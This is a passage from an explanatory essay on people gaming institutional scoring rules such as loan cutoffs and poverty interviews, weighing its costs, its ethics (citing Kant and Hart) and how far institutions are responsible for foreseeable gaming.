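Who pays for checking applicants depends on how the institution organizes the checks. In the original loan example, with 1,000 applicants and a bar at 60, the 100 people who game all end up at exactly 60, so the lender could investigate only that group. If it raised the bar to 70 instead, good borrowers would spend the value of 50 loans in total to reach it. Checking is cheaper overall if each check costs less than half the value of a loan, and the lender would pay for it. But a lender can shift the work to applicants by asking everyone for documents. A salaried worker may need only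 a payslip, while someone with several irregular jobs may need a year of records.

Some facts are also hard to check without intruding. An interviewer in Indonesia can see whether a house has a modern toilet, but would have to search the house to find a hidden television. Checks fail, too, when the checker has a reason to cheat. In Colombia, local officials ran the poverty interviews and apparently altered the answers, so an audit by the same officials would have achieved little.

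### Is gaming wrong?

The word "gaming" has a technical meaning, but it also carries a moral judgement, usually from the institution's point of view, as Miller and colleagues point out. People disagree about whether that judgement is fair.

Some gaming is plainly deceptive. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant discussed a man who gets a loan by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. Kant objected that if everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises. Much gaming also depends on trust, since a faked sign of quality works only while most such signs are real. On this view, a borrower who opens extra credit cards to look reliable also does something wrong, because he wants the lender to believe something false, even though he tells no lies.

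Other cases look more like ordinary self-presentation. A candidate who wears a suit to an interview deceives nobody, because both sides know the convention. An applicant who meets a published standard can likewise say that they did what the institution asked. A strategy-robust rule even depends on applicants adjusting to it. A lender that sets its cutoff at 70 wants good borrowers between 60 and 70 to raise their scores, and would lose their business if they refused on principle, so it can hardly condemn them for raising their scores. This defence is weaker for people who know they can't repay, since the lender set the higher cutoff to keep them out.

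Gaming can also be a defence against a poor measure. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks, who studied a system that estimates the risk to children in a family. The system counted past use of public services such as food stamps, so to look less risky, families might avoid help they needed, and few people would blame them. Miller and colleagues cite Jenna Burrell and colleagues, who argue that people can have a legitimate claim to some control over the rules used to judge them, whether or not they use that control to improve.

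This argument is most convincing when an applicant corrects the model's mistake. If a model underrates a good borrower, and the borrower games it just enough to get the loan, the lender gets the decision it wanted. A bad borrower who makes the same change doesn't have that excuse. But applicants may sincerely overestimate themselves, and the two cases look the same from the outside.

### Honest applicants and wasted effort

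When places are limited, gaming can harm other applicants as well as the institution. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their freedom by following shared rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. On this view, an honest applicant who loses a school place to someone who lied can complain that the liar owed them the same honesty.

The honest applicant's complaint is weaker when the rules allow the tactic, as with retaking a test, because they could have done the same. If they couldn't afford to, they still have a grievance, but mainly against the school for using a score that money can raise.

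Gaming can also be pure waste. When loans are limited and everyone is equally able to game, the same people get loans as if nobody had gamed, but some of them have spent money or effort to keep their places. They would all be better off if everyone stopped, yet a good borrower who stopped alone could lose the loan to someone less qualified. It seems harsh to blame a borrower who games only to avoid this. The lender is in a much better position to end the waste, because it can change the rule for everyone at once.

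### What institutions are responsible for

An institution might reply that it never told anyone to game its model, and that people are responsible for their own choices. Negligence law, which decides when careless people must pay for harm, gives this reply some support. A defendant often escapes liability when someone else's deliberate act caused the damage. But courts are less likely to excuse a defendant who should have guarded against that act.

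By that standard, responsibility depends on what an institution could have known. A lender may be excused for the first group of borrowers who game a new rule, but it has less excuse once its records show defaults accumulating among borrowers just above the cutoff. Employers who still treat a polished cover letter as proof of effort can now foresee gaming, and a government that gave its scoring formula to officials who also controlled the answers could have foreseen it too.

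An institution that can foresee gaming isn't obliged to stop all of it. A small amount of gaming may do less harm than setting a higher threshold, which burdens qualified people, or adding checks, which burden honest ones. The institution can fairly be expected to find out who would lose under each option and count those losses in its decision.

Its own accounts won't always give it a reason to do this, because they omit the good applicants who lost their places to people who gamed the model.
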